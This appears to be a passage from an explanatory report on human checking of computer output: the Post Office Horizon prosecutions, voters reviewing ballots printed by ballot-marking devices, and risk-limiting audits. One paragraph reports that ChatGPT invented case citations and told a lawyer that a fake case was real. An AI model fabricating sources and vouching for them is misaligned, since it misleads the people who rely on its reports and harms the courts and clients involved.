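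The Post Office generally made subpostmasters pay for shortfalls, and many used their savings. Others signed accounts they knew didn't match the cash, often because they saw no other way to keep the branch open, which exposed them to charges of false accounting. The Post Office could prosecute subpostmasters itself, and it used Horizon's figures as evidence that money was missing. According to Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes the double edged sword of justice* (2025), courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years.

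Convictions rose from about eight a year to more than 50. Someone who trusted the Horizon software could conclude that it was at last exposing thieves, though a doubter might have taken the increase as a warning.

The law of evidence made the figures harder to challenge. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that the computer was working properly, or that any faults had not affected its output. Since the section was repealed, courts have presumed that computers work properly unless evidence shows otherwise, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. A speaker in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) said the repeal had in effect reversed the burden of proof in some cases.

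Defendants can rebut the presumption with evidence of a fault. But the Post Office and Fujitsu had the error records, and Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* notes that subpostmasters lacked the computing and forensic accounting skills to find faults themselves. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, did have an expert witness who questioned Horizon at her trial in 2010. Her lawyers also argued that the trial was unfair without more of the records, but she was still sent to prison while pregnant.

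Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* describes the rule as presuming that machines work properly if they seem to the user to be working properly, a test that silent errors always pass. The article's author knew of no case in which anyone had quoted the presumption in court. It may still have had an effect, because prosecutors didn't have to prove that the computer was reliable and so had no need to mention it.

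Section 69 might not have prevented the convictions. In 1993 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that a store detective familiar with a shop's tills could vouch for them. The Post Office had a much more impressive witness, a Fujitsu engineer who testified at Misra's trial. Requiring proof that a computer works does little good if a witness can provide it without examining the error records. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a group of academic researchers, told the government that both section 69 and the presumption that followed it were outdated.

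About 550 subpostmasters sued the Post Office, and their civil case finally led to a thorough examination of Horizon. Computer experts for both sides studied Fujitsu's internal records. In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser found that software errors had caused shortfalls in branch accounts many times and that the version in use until 2010 was "not remotely robust." He also found that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge.

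The Post Office agreed to pay £57.75 million to settle the case. Most of the money went to lawyers and the companies that had funded the case. No subpostmaster with a shortfall of a few thousand pounds could have afforded such a check alone. In May 2024, Parliament passed a law quashing the convictions.

Changing the presumption has taken longer. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on it in January 2025. Computer Weekly quoted justice minister Sarah Sackman as saying that accepting digital evidence with "no questions asked" could devastate people's lives. But the ministry warned that making prosecutors prove that every device works could delay trials, since a fraud case can involve thousands of digital documents.

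One compromise would be to keep the presumption for a text message that a phone has only stored, but not for a balance that software has calculated. Whoever relied on the balance would have to disclose the system's known errors, which would put the burden on the party best able to check.

In February 2026, *Victims and Courts Bill*, a briefing from the law reform charity JUSTICE, backed an amendment to set conditions for using computer evidence in criminal trials. In a further debate on March 10, also reproduced by Parallel Parliament, Lord Beamish complained of the "absurdity" that the law would still treat computer evidence as reliable. He asked the minister to pursue the matter through the rules of civil as well as criminal procedure, which suggests the government preferred changing court rules to abolishing the presumption. Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial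 legal presumption on computer evidence* quotes another minister, Lord Stockwood, as promising a "logical conclusion." In September 2026, the government's website still listed the review as a closed call for evidence, with no outcome. The presumption therefore seems to remain in force almost seven years after the judgment.

### Court filings with invented citations

Lawyers have also submitted computer output to courts without checking it properly. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and accepted the answer that it was. Searching for the case in a legal database would have been a much better check. Some programmers in the coding experiment made a similar mistake when they asked the agent to check its own work.

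The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps the best-known public list of court cases involving material invented by AI. The list had passed 500 cases by November 2025 and has continued to grow. This is evidence that many people file work without checking it adequately, but it doesn't show that people are checking less often than before, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI.

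The number of briefs with invented citations that reach the courts can rise even when lawyers check a larger share of their AI drafts. Suppose lawyers prepare 10,000 briefs with AI in one year, 5 percent of the drafts contain an invented citation, and lawyers check 80 percent of the drafts and catch every invented citation in those. Then 100 faulty briefs reach the courts. If lawyers prepare 50,000 briefs the next year with the same error rate and check 90 percent of them, 250 faulty briefs get through. The number of known faulty filings also rises when judges and opposing lawyers look harder for fake citations, and it includes filings by people without lawyers, who may not know how to verify a case.

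### Hindsight and blame

Accident reports also lack denominators, because investigators rarely study ships that arrive safely. If 90 percent of all crews skipped the comparison between GPS and Loran-C, and skipping it made no difference to safety, investigators would still find that about 90 percent of the crews in groundings had skipped it. A single case can still show that a particular check would have worked. On the Royal Majesty, a proper comparison late in the voyage would have revealed the error.

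Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. Nobody knows how many operators watched their phones on those trips without hitting anyone. In the month-long Volvo study, one group of drivers was distracted about a third of the time with the automation on. The measures differ, but the Tempe operator's 34 percent may have been less unusual than the crash that followed.

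Knowing the outcome also affects how people judge the evidence. In experiments the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who knew how a historical conflict had ended rated that ending as more likely than people who didn't, even when asked to ignore what they knew. The table of warnings on the Royal Majesty has the same problem, because it lists the useful evidence in order and leaves out everything else the officers saw and heard in those hours.

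The NTSB thought it reasonable that the second officer did not respond to the fishing boat's radio call, partly because the position given in the call was about 17 miles from where he believed his ship was. But it faulted him for ignoring the red lights, which also did not fit with the ship being in the traffic lanes. The distinction is defensible, since the call could have been meant for another ship while the lights were visible from his own, but it is easier to draw once one knows where the ship was.

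The NTSB's Tempe report cites Moray and Inagaki's 2000 paper to support its account of complacency, although they had objected that the term can be used to blame operators for poor design. By their standard, operators are complacent only if they looked less often than they should have. The Tempe operator clearly did, because the operator was watching a television show while supposed to be monitoring the test car. The Royal Majesty's officers probably did too, since they could easily have compared the receivers but didn't. However, whoever designed and installed the alarm is at fault for the officers' failure to hear a one-second chirp from another room.

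The NTSB also wrote that research consistently finds humans "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. That is too sweeping, because people in the 1993 flight simulation monitored very well when they had nothing else to do. To the extent that it is true, it counts against the employer at least as much as the operator, because a company that knows people are bad at a job should not leave one person to do it alone at night with nobody checking the video. Prosecutors in Arizona decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. They did charge the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

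## Whether voters check the ballots that machines print

A voter whose ballot-marking device prints the wrong name has much the same problem as the subpostmasters, who could see that Horizon's figures were wrong but couldn't prove it. Voting is secret, so nobody else saw which name the voter touched, and by the time the paper comes out, the screen usually no longer shows the choice. If the voter doesn't notice the error, nobody else can, because every later count or audit starts from the paper.

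### How many voters have to notice

Officials don't need every voter to check, because they can investigate once enough people complain. Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues worked out how many complaints an attack would cause in a 2020 paper, *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* Suppose a candidate leads by 1 percent and each polling place has 1,000 voters, so the lead is ten votes per polling place. Switching five votes to the opponent wipes it out, since each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. But some voters will notice and ask for a new ballot, so the attacker has to alter more than five. If voters correct a share d of the altered ballots, then

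complaints per polling place = 5 × d/(1 − d)

If voters correct 20 percent of the altered ballots, the attacker has to alter an average of 6.25 ballots, and 1.25 voters complain. If they correct 80 percent, the attacker has to alter 25, and 20 voters complain. Poll workers would probably assume that a single voter who complained had touched the wrong choice by accident, but 20 complaints would be hard to explain that way.

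### A mock election with rigged machines

In 2019, Bernhard and colleagues set up a mock polling place in two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan, to measure what share of printed errors voters correct. They modified old touchscreen voting machines to print ballots. The 241 participants thought they were testing how easy a new machine was to use. They voted in 13 contests from the city's 2018 ballot, and the machine altered one contest on every printout. An observer noted who looked at the printout for at least two seconds.

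Ninety-one people voted without any encouragement to check their printouts. Forty percent of them looked at the printout, and six (6.6 percent) told a poll worker that something was wrong. The other participants saw a sign, heard a spoken prompt, or had a prompt and a written list of candidates to vote for. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that everyone who complained was among those the observer saw looking at the printout.

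| What participants received | Participants | Looked at printout | Told a poll worker | Share of lookers who told one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91 | 40% | 6.6% | 17% |
| Sign above the scanner | 30 | 13% | 6.7% | 50% (2 of 4) |
| Instruction to check, given on arrival | 30 | 47% | 6.7% | 14% |
| Reminder after printing that the paper is the official record | 25 | 92% | 16% | 17% |
| Question after printing: had they reviewed each selection? | 31 | 39% | 13% | 33% |
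| List of candidates and the reminder | 13 | 100% | 38% | 38% |
| List of candidates and the question | 21 | 95% | 86% | 90% |

The sign did not measurably help, and 11 of the 30 people in that group never noticed it. Instructions on arrival didn't help either, perhaps because people had to fill in a whole ballot before they could act on them. Spoken prompts after printing raised the share who told a poll worker about the error to 14 percent on average. Among the 26 people who had a list and followed it exactly, 73 percent noticed the error.

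By the formula above, a 6.6 percent correction rate would produce about one complaint for every three polling places. A rate of 14 percent would still produce fewer than one complaint per polling place, and a rate of 73 percent would produce between 13 and 14.

The reminder about the official record got nearly everyone to look, but they were no better at finding the error than people who looked without a prompt. Many presumably glanced at the paper out of politeness. Counting only how many voters looked would overstate how well the reminder worked.

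### Why a list helps

In the Houston mock election described earlier, 76 percent of those who looked found something wrong, which seemed to show that people find errors if they look. But in Ann Arbor, most of the people who looked without being prompted did not report an error.

The difference may come from the lists. Kortum and colleagues gave everyone in Houston a list of candidates and let them keep it until they had cast their ballots. Across the two Ann Arbor groups that had lists, 23 of the 33 people who looked (70 percent) reported the error, close to Houston's 76 percent. Half of the Houston printouts also had 40 percent of their contests altered, so there were more errors to find. Checking a printout against a list seems to be easier than checking it against one's memory of 13 choices.

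This makes the Houston result less encouraging for real elections, where many voters don't bring a list. Bernhard and colleagues tentatively recommend that voters write one at home, but they didn't test such lists. The lists they handed out were random mixtures of candidates from both parties, which may have made people check more carefully than they would check their own choices.

The experiments' results differ more sharply on how many people look without a prompt. In Ann Arbor, 40 percent looked, but in Houston only 2 percent did until instructions raised the share to 44 percent. Nearly all of the 25 Houston participants who looked had therefore heard or read that they should check. The Ann Arbor observer generously counted any look of two seconds, but that may not explain the whole gap. Kortum and colleagues think real voters would look more often than their participants did, because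 real voters care who wins.

People were also less likely to look at longer printouts. In Houston, 33 percent looked at a printout with five contests, and 14 percent looked at one with 40.

In *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*, Kortum, Byrne and colleagues (2022) told 64 people beforehand that their job was to find any differences between the printout and how they had voted, so participants didn't have to decide for themselves whether to check. They could again keep a list. Across 1,440 contests, they missed three alterations and marked one correct contest as wrong, an accuracy of 99.7 percent. But most contests were correct, so someone who marked nothing would have scored about 84 percent. A better measure is the share of altered contests they caught, which was 221 of 224, or nearly 99 percent.

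Ordinary people can check printed ballots almost perfectly when they know they are supposed to, have a list to check against and take their time. They took an average of 57 seconds to check five contests and 226 seconds to check 40. If 1,000 voters came over a 12-hour day and each spent 226 seconds checking, about five would be checking at any moment. Kortum and colleagues suggest a separate checking station between the ballot-marking devices and the ballot box, so that voters who check don't hold up the queue for the devices. Verified Voting (2020) similarly recommended space to check and a combination of prompts when Georgia was preparing to use ballot-marking devices statewide.

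Even careful voters may check some contests more closely than others. In the unprompted Ann Arbor groups, 37 people had an alteration in one of the top five contests, such as governor or senator, and five of them described it in the exit survey. Only about two of the other 54 did. An attacker would therefore run less risk of detection by changing a county commission race than by changing the race for governor.

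Voters who notice an error may still not report it. Of the 44 people who mentioned a discrepancy in the survey, five thought they might have caused it themselves. Several others said they wouldn't know what to do about a wrong ballot in a real election.

### What voters in Georgia did and what they said

Georgia used touchscreens without paper ballots for 18 years, then switched to ballot-marking devices in 2020. The secretary of state's office commissioned a study of whether voters read the new printouts, and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution obtained it through a public records request. Observers at 39 precincts watched more than 4,000 people vote on Election Day in 2020.

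| Time spent looking at the printed ballot | Share of voters |
|---|---|
| Did not check it | 20% |
| Less than one second | 31% |
| One to five seconds | 30% |
| More than five seconds | 19% |

In the study, 49 percent of voters looked at their printed ballots for at least a second. Brad Raffensperger, Georgia's secretary of state, said this demonstrated "once and for all" that the system was accurate and easy to use. Trey Hood, a political scientist who co-wrote the study, pointed out that the other half weren't checking.

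In the 2022 experiment, people with the 40-contest ballot needed between five and six seconds per contest, so about four in five Georgia voters spent less time on the whole ballot than those people spent on one contest. A voter could find the name of a presidential candidate in that time, but not read down to the sheriff. Appel, DeMillo and Stark (2020), in *Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters*, describe similar behavior at a polling place in Tennessee in 2018. Half the voters there didn't look at their printouts, and those who did spent an average of four seconds on 18 or more choices.

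Georgia voters described their own behavior very differently. In a survey shortly after the November election, 90 percent of those who had used the devices said they had double-checked the printed ballot before scanning it. The Center for Election Innovation & Research reported this figure in *Confidence in the 2020-2021 Elections in Georgia* (2021) and called it "a remarkably high level of ballot verification". The center also held the contract that paid for the observation study.

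The respondents may have answered honestly. The observers saw about 80 percent of voters at least glance at the paper, and some people would call a glance double-checking. The survey may also have included early voters, whom the observers didn't watch, and people who answer questions about elections may be more conscientious than those who don't. But a survey that counts a half-second glance as a check can't reliably show whether a misprint would be discovered.

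The observers couldn't measure how many errors voters would have found, because no one reported a misprinted ballot. If voters who looked for at least a second had been as successful as the people in Ann Arbor who looked without being prompted, about 8 percent of all voters would have reported an error. With Houston's success rate, the figure would have been 37 percent. This wide range is hard to narrow without knowing how many voters had lists.

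### No baseline from before the machines

Like the Houston experiment, the other studies have no baseline from before automation, so the low rates don't show that the machines made voters less careful. They also don't show a decline over time, because the researchers observed each voter only once. Georgia had no baseline to use, since in-person voters had not had paper ballots for 18 years.

Chapman, Baumeister and Quesenbery (2024) came closest to comparing how often voters check hand-marked and machine-printed ballots, in *How Voters Review and Verify Ballots*. They watched 35 people in Boston, Los Angeles and Baltimore vote in a mock election, first by hand and then on one of three ballot-marking devices. They had usable observations of the final check for 34 people. With the hand-marked ballot, five people checked carefully, 11 checked a little and 18 didn't check. With the printed ballot,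 11 checked carefully, 10 checked a little and 13 didn't check. Overall, 62 percent did some kind of final check of the printed ballot, compared with 47 percent for the hand-marked ballot.

That is the opposite of what we would expect if automation made people complacent, but the evidence is weak. Everyone voted by hand first and then filled in a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they could verify their ballot. This gave them a hint that the researchers were interested in checking before they used the machine. People who fill in an oval with a pen also see the mark as they make it, so they have less reason to look again. Chapman and colleagues draw no statistical conclusions from such a small group.

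Their interviews are more useful, because they suggest why people don't check a device they have never used. Fewer than half the participants understood that their vote counted only when the printed ballot went into the ballot box. Some thought the machine had already recorded their vote and the paper was a receipt. Others had reviewed their choices on the screen and assumed the printer would print them correctly, as their printer at home does. The devices' messages encouraged this. Just before printing, one message told voters that this was their "last chance" to make changes, although a voter who finds a mistake on the printed ballot can normally ask for a new one.

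Voters can develop any of these misunderstandings without seeing the machines perform well for months, so the misunderstandings fit a checking rate that is low from the first day better than one that falls as trust builds.

Participants checked their printed ballots most often on the device that worked worst, which had a touchscreen that was slow to respond. All ten people who used it looked over their ballots at least briefly, compared with 11 of the 24 who used the other two devices. Perhaps the slow screen made them suspicious of the printer. But this device also printed a ballot with filled-in ovals instead of a list, and its users came from a place where people were used to marking ballots by hand, so the screen may not have been a factor.

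### A misprint in Northampton County

Voters in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, found a real misprint in November 2023. The ballot asked whether two state judges, Jack Panella and Victor Stabile, should each stay on the bench. An employee of the voting machines' manufacturer, Election Systems & Software, had made a programming mistake that swapped the two answers in the printed text. If a voter chose yes for Panella and no for Stabile, the paper showed the reverse.

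The county had tested the machines in October. Walker (2024) reports in *Missing voting machine documents raise concern about Pa. county's testing processes* that the testers never tried a ballot with a yes for one judge and a no for the other. Only such a ballot could have revealed the mistake, because swapping two identical answers changes nothing. Voters who split their votes on Election Day were the first to try that combination.

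The error affected all the machines in use, more than 300 according to the county executive. WHYY's *Voting machines in one Pennsylvania county flip votes for judges* (2023) reported that the county got a court order allowing it to keep using the machines and had poll workers warn people before they voted. The machines counted votes from a barcode, and officials said the barcodes were correct, so the misprint didn't change the count.

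A careful voter who went back and reversed both choices to correct the words on the paper would have made the barcode wrong.

The case shows that voters can catch an error that professional testers have missed, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they would catch an attack. The swap was on every machine in the county, and voters who had split their votes needed to compare only two lines. If one in 100 of those voters had noticed, the county would probably have heard about it. An attacker who altered one ballot in 100 could expect far fewer complaints. Neither report gives the number of split ballots or complaints, so a detection rate cannot be calculated.

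The testing records show that officials' checks can also be incomplete. Walker went through four boxes of the records and found more than 150 documents or sets of documents missing. More than 200 checklists were blank on the back, and none had a supervisor's initials. On one, the inspector had answered no to every question, as if the machine had failed every test. No checklist had a serial number, so nobody could tell whether that machine was faulty or the inspector had misunderstood the form.

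This can't easily be blamed on years of smooth elections, because the county had had trouble before. In 2019, its testing missed a calibration error when staff used a feature that made the machines generate their own test ballots. The county later switched to entering test votes by hand, and after Walker's investigation it added a section for a supervisor to complete. Pennsylvania now specifies which voting patterns testers must try.

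### Should everyone use these devices?

Appel and colleagues argue that anyone who can mark a ballot with a pen should do so, partly because few voters check what a machine prints. Suppose hacked devices switch votes on 5 percent of ballots, 10 percent of voters check carefully, and half of those whose ballots were changed notice. Then one voter in 400 asks for a new ballot, and the attacker still shifts the margin by about 9.5 percentage points. (The paper says 9.75, but correcting a switched vote changes the margin by two votes, not one.) By one estimate, each of Georgia's devices served about 260 voters, so a typical device would produce fewer than one complaint.

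They argue that officials could do little with those complaints. If one complaint per 400 voters were enough to cancel an election, a few liars could cancel any election they expected to lose. If complaints led only to an investigation, experts might find malicious software, but they could never prove that there had been none. Even if they found it, they couldn't work out who had won, because the paper ballots would be wrong. When a faulty scanner miscounts hand-marked ballots, the paper is still correct and people can count it.

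Wallach (2019), in *On the security of ballot marking devices*, replies that officials can test the machines while voting is under way. A tester goes to a randomly chosen device, votes according to a script, compares the printout with the script and keeps the test ballot out of the ballot box. A voter who complains may have touched the wrong name, but a tester with a script has proof. If a device alters a share p of ballots, the chance that n tests catch it at least once is

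1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 percent of ballots are altered, 300 tests have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one alteration, and 500 tests have a 99 percent chance. The number of tests needed doesn't depend on how many people vote, so the method suits large counties. Wallach estimates that Harris County, Texas, which had 1.2 million voters in 2018, could do about 500 tests with 52 two-person teams, each doing about nine over the whole voting period.

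Tampering is harder to catch by testing in small contests. In Stark's example, malware alters 14 of the 2,800 ballots in an election, enough to overcome a 1 percent margin. Testers would have to examine 539 ballots, nearly one for every five cast, to have a 95 percent chance of finding an altered one. Wallach calls this example cherry-picked, but concedes that Harris County has a similar problem. If an attacker altered 400 ballots in one small city's local contest, 300 tests spread over the county would have only about a 10 percent chance of catching the attack.

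Malware could also evade testing by altering ballots only for people who vote slowly or use large text, since testers might do neither. Wallach proposes that testers imitate real voters, using scripts based on past ballots and on how long people take to vote. That seems possible, but it would turn a simple test into a large research project for a county election office.

Wallach also proposes tracking spoiled ballots, which voters hand back in exchange for new ones. If 1 percent of a county's 200,000 voters normally spoil a ballot, officials would expect 2,000 spoiled ballots, and about 74 more than that would be statistically unusual. If one voter in ten noticed a misprint, an attacker could alter about 740 ballots and shift the margin by 0.74 percentage points before the extra spoiled ballots stood out.

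This relies on knowing the normal rate precisely. An increase from 2,000 to 2,074 is less than 4 percent, and a confusing ballot design or more new voters could easily cause it. Wallach acknowledged in 2019 that nobody yet knew the normal rate for these devices. He also thought one in ten was a pessimistic estimate of how many voters would notice, but the unprompted rate in Ann Arbor was even lower.

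The two sides disagree less than they seem to about what happens after someone discovers that machines have altered votes. Wallach agrees that officials can't recover the original votes. He would treat a large attack like a hurricane that destroys ballots, using emergency laws that allow a new election. He hopes the risk of discovery would deter attackers. It may deter a local fraudster, but a foreign government could consider a canceled American election a success.

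Live testing is still worth doing wherever people already use the devices, and Kortum and colleagues also recommend it. It doesn't depend on voters checking their ballots, and it can detect a widespread attack in a large county. But it is a poor reason to buy the devices for everyone, because it adds a difficult job to detect a problem that hand-marked ballots don't have.

The best argument for wider use of ballot-printing machines is that people make mistakes with pens. In the comparison by Chapman and colleagues, 11 people made a confirmed error on the hand-marked ballot and only one fixed it. On the machines, 16 people made an error and 11 fixed it, usually because the screen let them change a choice or showed what they had left out. Voters therefore cast ten faulty ballots by hand and five by machine. Such mistakes usually hurt candidates roughly at random, whereas an attacker would make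 every change favor the same candidate. There are exceptions, such as the badly laid out "butterfly ballot" in Palm Beach County, Florida, in 2000, which may have taken more votes from one candidate than from another.

### Voters who need the devices

People who are blind or can't use their hands may be unable to mark a paper ballot by hand without help, and the Help America Vote Act entitles them to vote privately and independently. More than 20 years after the act, Quesenbery and Baumeister (2024), in *Innovation for accessible and secure voting*, see no clear way to make voting accessible without adding security risks, or to make it secure without adding barriers for voters with disabilities.

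The voters who most need ballot-marking devices may be the least able to check the ballots they print. Chapman and colleagues describe tests in Pennsylvania in which blind voters tried to read printed ballots with their own reading devices. They couldn't read any ballot that used filled-in ovals, and had only partial success with ballots that listed their choices. Center for Civic Design's *Legibility of Summary-Style Printed Ballots* suggests having a machine read the marked ballot back to the voter, or showing it on a screen at the scanner. Ideally that machine would not share software with the one that printed the ballot, because an attacker could use the shared software to falsify both the ballot and the readback.

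Keeping the devices for people who ask for them would make an attack much harder to hide. Bernhard and colleagues consider a contest with a 0.5 percent margin in which officials act once 1 percent of the people using the devices complain. If everyone uses them, voters have to catch 80 percent of alterations to trigger a response. In Maryland, where only 1.8 percent of voters used them, an attacker would have to alter at least one in seven of those ballots to change the result, and voters would need to catch only 6.7 percent of the alterations. Unprompted voters in Ann Arbor caught about that share, though blind voters without a way to read the paper might not.

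A ballot-marking device that comes out only on request can end up switched off in a corner, with nobody who remembers how to work it. Disabled voters also have a reasonable claim to vote the same way as everyone else. One recommendation for Georgia's new system, in a document submitted to the U.S. House of Representatives (2023), called for equal access and favored ballot-marking devices because voters and officials there were already used to touchscreens.

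### What the law requires

Federal law requires that voters be able to verify their choices and change them before casting a ballot, but it does not require voters to check. The observers in Georgia saw many people cast their ballots without checking them.

State lawmakers have paid more attention to barcodes than to whether voters check their ballots. In 2024 Georgia passed a ban, effective July 1, 2026, on using QR codes to count votes, because voters can't read them. But the legislature never approved another way to count, and as the deadline approached, one lawmaker warned that election workers would probably have to count millions of ballots by hand (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Georgia's special legislative session ends with no redistricting*, 2026). A special session moved the deadline to January 1, 2028 (ACLU of Georgia, *Special session ends with important wins for Georgia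 voters*, 2026). The governor signed the change on June 25, and it also requires a committee to recommend standards for new equipment (Ballotpedia, 2026).

Wallach favors getting rid of barcodes too, since a scanner can read printed words. But fraud is easier to discover when the barcode doesn't match the words beside it, because anyone with the right equipment can find the mismatch on the paper. If the device prints the wrong name in both places, comparing them won't reveal the fraud. Removing the barcode would ensure that voters and scanners read the same words, but voters would still have to check that the words match their choices.

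## Audits of machine-counted votes

Once a ballot is in the box, nobody can check whether it matches what the voter wanted, but officials can still check whether the scanners counted it correctly. Counting every ballot by hand would do this but could take days. In a risk-limiting audit, officials first check a small random sample by hand. They stop if the sample supports the reported winner strongly enough, and check more ballots if it doesn't. Philip Stark, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, devised the method in the late 2000s.

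### From sealed boxes to a random sample

Suppose a county's scanners count 500,000 ballots and give one candidate for county executive 52 percent of the vote and the other 48 percent. Before the audit, staff have to keep the ballots in sealed containers, record everyone who handles them, and confirm that the number of ballots matches the number of people who voted. If a box went missing, even a perfect count of the remaining ballots would be little evidence that the reported result was right.

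Staff then publish a ballot manifest, which IFES's *Risk-Limiting Audits* (2021) defines as a log of where and how officials have stored the ballots. An entry might read "box 12, 400 ballots". Staff should compile the manifest from the paper ballots, not the voting system, because a list from the system would omit any ballots the system had lost. In Humboldt County, California, election software dropped 197 ballots from the 2008 count without warning.

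Officials also have to commit to the machine results before anyone knows which ballots the audit will cover. For a runoff in June 2026, Georgia used a hash, a short code calculated from the file of batch totals. Changing a single total would change the code. According to the Georgia Secretary of State's *Raffensperger Announces Primary Runoff Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (2026), anyone could check the published file against the code posted on Twitter to confirm that it contained the totals the audit started with.

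Officials wait until then to draw a random number in public. Georgia state employees rolled 20 ten-sided dice in November 2026, according to WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026), and Texas officials did the same the following week. A computer program turns the number into a list of ballots to pull, such as the 217th ballot in box 12. Verified Voting's *Risk-Limiting Audit Methods* (2020) says that officials must publish the random number and the formulas for choosing ballots and calculating the risk, and must let observers see every ballot they audit. An observer with a laptop can then check that officials pulled the right ballots.

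People read the votes on the sampled ballots and compare them with the machine's results. If the evidence is strong enough, the audit ends. Otherwise, staff draw more ballots. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count all the paper ballots by hand, and the hand count replaces the machine's result.

The clerk in the earlier example stopped checking after 158 clean outputs. A county can't do the same in a risk-limiting audit, because the sample size depends on the margin and the risk limit, not on how many earlier audits found no errors.

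### What a 5 percent risk limit means

*Overstatement-Net-Equivalent Risk-Limiting Audit* (Stark, 2023) formally defines an audit with a risk limit of α as one that has at least a 1 − α probability of correcting any wrong outcome and never changes a correct one. An outcome is wrong if a full hand count of the paper records would find a different winner. If the reported winner lost, an audit with a 5 percent risk limit therefore has at least a 95 percent chance of leading to a full hand count.

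The 5 percent limit applies only to contests where the machines named the wrong winner, so the share of wrong winners among those who pass an audit is likely to be far smaller. Suppose the machines name the wrong winner in 100 of 10,000 contests, which is surely far more than they do in practice. Audits with a 5 percent limit would confirm the 9,900 correct results and, on average, at most five of the 100 wrong ones. At most about one in 2,000 of the confirmed winners would then be wrong.

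The limit applies even when the machines changed just enough votes to turn a tie into a win, which is harder to detect than any larger error.

### Why 156 ballots can be enough

If scanners report 52–48 in a race that was really tied, they must have misread at least 2 percent of the ballots, because moving one vote from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes. If auditors can compare individual ballots with the machine's record of the same ballots, each random draw has at least a 2 percent chance of exposing an error. The chance of finding no errors in n draws is at most 0.98ⁿ, which falls below 5 percent at 149 ballots.

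In practice, auditors use a slightly larger sample so that one discrepancy doesn't automatically lead to a full hand count. If they find no discrepancies, the number they need is

ballots = −2 × 1.04 × ln(risk limit) ÷ margin

For a 5 percent limit and a margin of 0.04, this gives 156 ballots. The factor of 1.04 allows for discrepancies. If the machine recorded a vote for the winner on a ballot that a person reads as blank, the reported margin was one vote too large, and auditors need to check about 34 more ballots to make up for it. If the person reads a vote for the loser, the error is two votes and they need to check about 170 more. The online calculator *rlacalc* has separate boxes for one-vote and two-vote errors.

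The county's size barely affects how many ballots need checking. A county with five million ballots and the same margin would also need a sample of about 156. Selecting ballots at random works like stirring a pot of soup, which lets a cook judge the whole pot from one spoonful, however large the pot is.

The margin must be measured as a share of all the ballots from which auditors draw the sample. If a city council race appears on only one ballot in 20 and auditors draw from the whole county, they need to sample about 20 times as many ballots unless they know which ballots contain the race.

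### Without a record of each ballot

With many voting systems, auditors can't match each machine record to its paper ballot. They can still draw ballots at random and tally them, a method known as ballot polling, but they need a much larger sample.

In the 52–48 race, a typical sample of 156 ballots would contain about 81 votes for the winner and 75 for the loser. That is weak evidence that the winner really won, because even in a tied race, a given candidate would get 81 or more votes in about a third of such samples. In ballot polling, each vote for the loser cancels most of the evidence from a vote for the winner. When auditors instead compare each ballot with its machine record, every match is evidence that the machine works, whichever candidate the ballot favors.

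The usual calculation starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.04 for each vote for the reported winner and by 0.96 for each vote for the loser, and stops when the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the risk limit. After 100 typical ballots, the score has risen by only about 8 percent. On average, auditors need about

2 × ln(20) ÷ 0.04² = 3,750 ballots

That is 24 times as many as with individual comparison, and an unlucky sample could require twice that number. This formula squares the margin, so halving the margin quadruples the sample, whereas with individual comparison it only doubles the sample.

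| Reported result | Comparing individual ballots | Ballot polling, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | 31 | 150 |
| 56–44 | 52 | 420 |
| 52–48 | 156 | 3,750 |
| 50.5–49.5 | 623 | 60,000 |

Individual comparison saves work during the audit but requires more preparation. In a Rhode Island trial, officials estimated that setting up the ballot records would take about six times as long as the audit itself. The state used ballot polling for the 2020 presidential election.

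Auditors in Georgia use another method, in which they count whole batches of ballots and compare each count with the machine's total. They don't have to find single sheets in a stack, but they count far more ballots. Stark reports that Georgia's 2022 audit tallied more than 231,000 ballot cards, when the expected number was about 103,000. Stark's method gives every ballot an artificial record, chosen so that the records in each batch add up to the machine's total. Auditors can then compare individual ballots with these records even if the scanner kept no record of each ballot. Stark estimates that Georgia would have needed to check about 1,300 cards with this method.

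### Auditing a fixed share

Most states require traditional audits, which usually cover a set share of precincts or machines whatever the margin. In Texas, for example, Adkins (2026) tells counties in *Election Advisory No. 2026-18* to hand-count ballots from at least three Election Day polling places and three early voting places, or from 1 percent of polling places.

A random sample of 156 ballots from a whole county can detect errors more reliably than a count of every ballot in 1 percent of its precincts. Suppose the county in the example has 500 precincts with 1,000 ballots each, and faulty software switched 250 votes in each of 40 precincts, enough to turn a tie into a 52–48 win. In a 1 percent sample of precincts, staff would count 5,000 ballots from five precincts, but a random choice of five would miss all 40 affected precincts about two times in three. A random sample of 156 ballots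 from the whole county would miss every switched vote only about 4 percent of the time. Errors tend to cluster by precinct, so auditors who read 1,000 ballots from one precinct may learn little about the other 499.

Auditing a fixed share of the ballots can also mean counting too many. In a landslide, staff count thousands more ballots than they need to. In a very close race, they may count too few, and no rule requires them to continue.

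Small audits can catch errors that affect every precinct. In March 2012, officials in Palm Beach County, Florida, announced the winners of council elections in the village of Wellington. During the routine audit afterward, staff found that the software had assigned vote totals to the wrong contests. A court-approved public hand count showed that two of the declared winners had lost. Because the mix-up affected the whole village, a larger sample would not have been much more likely to reveal it.

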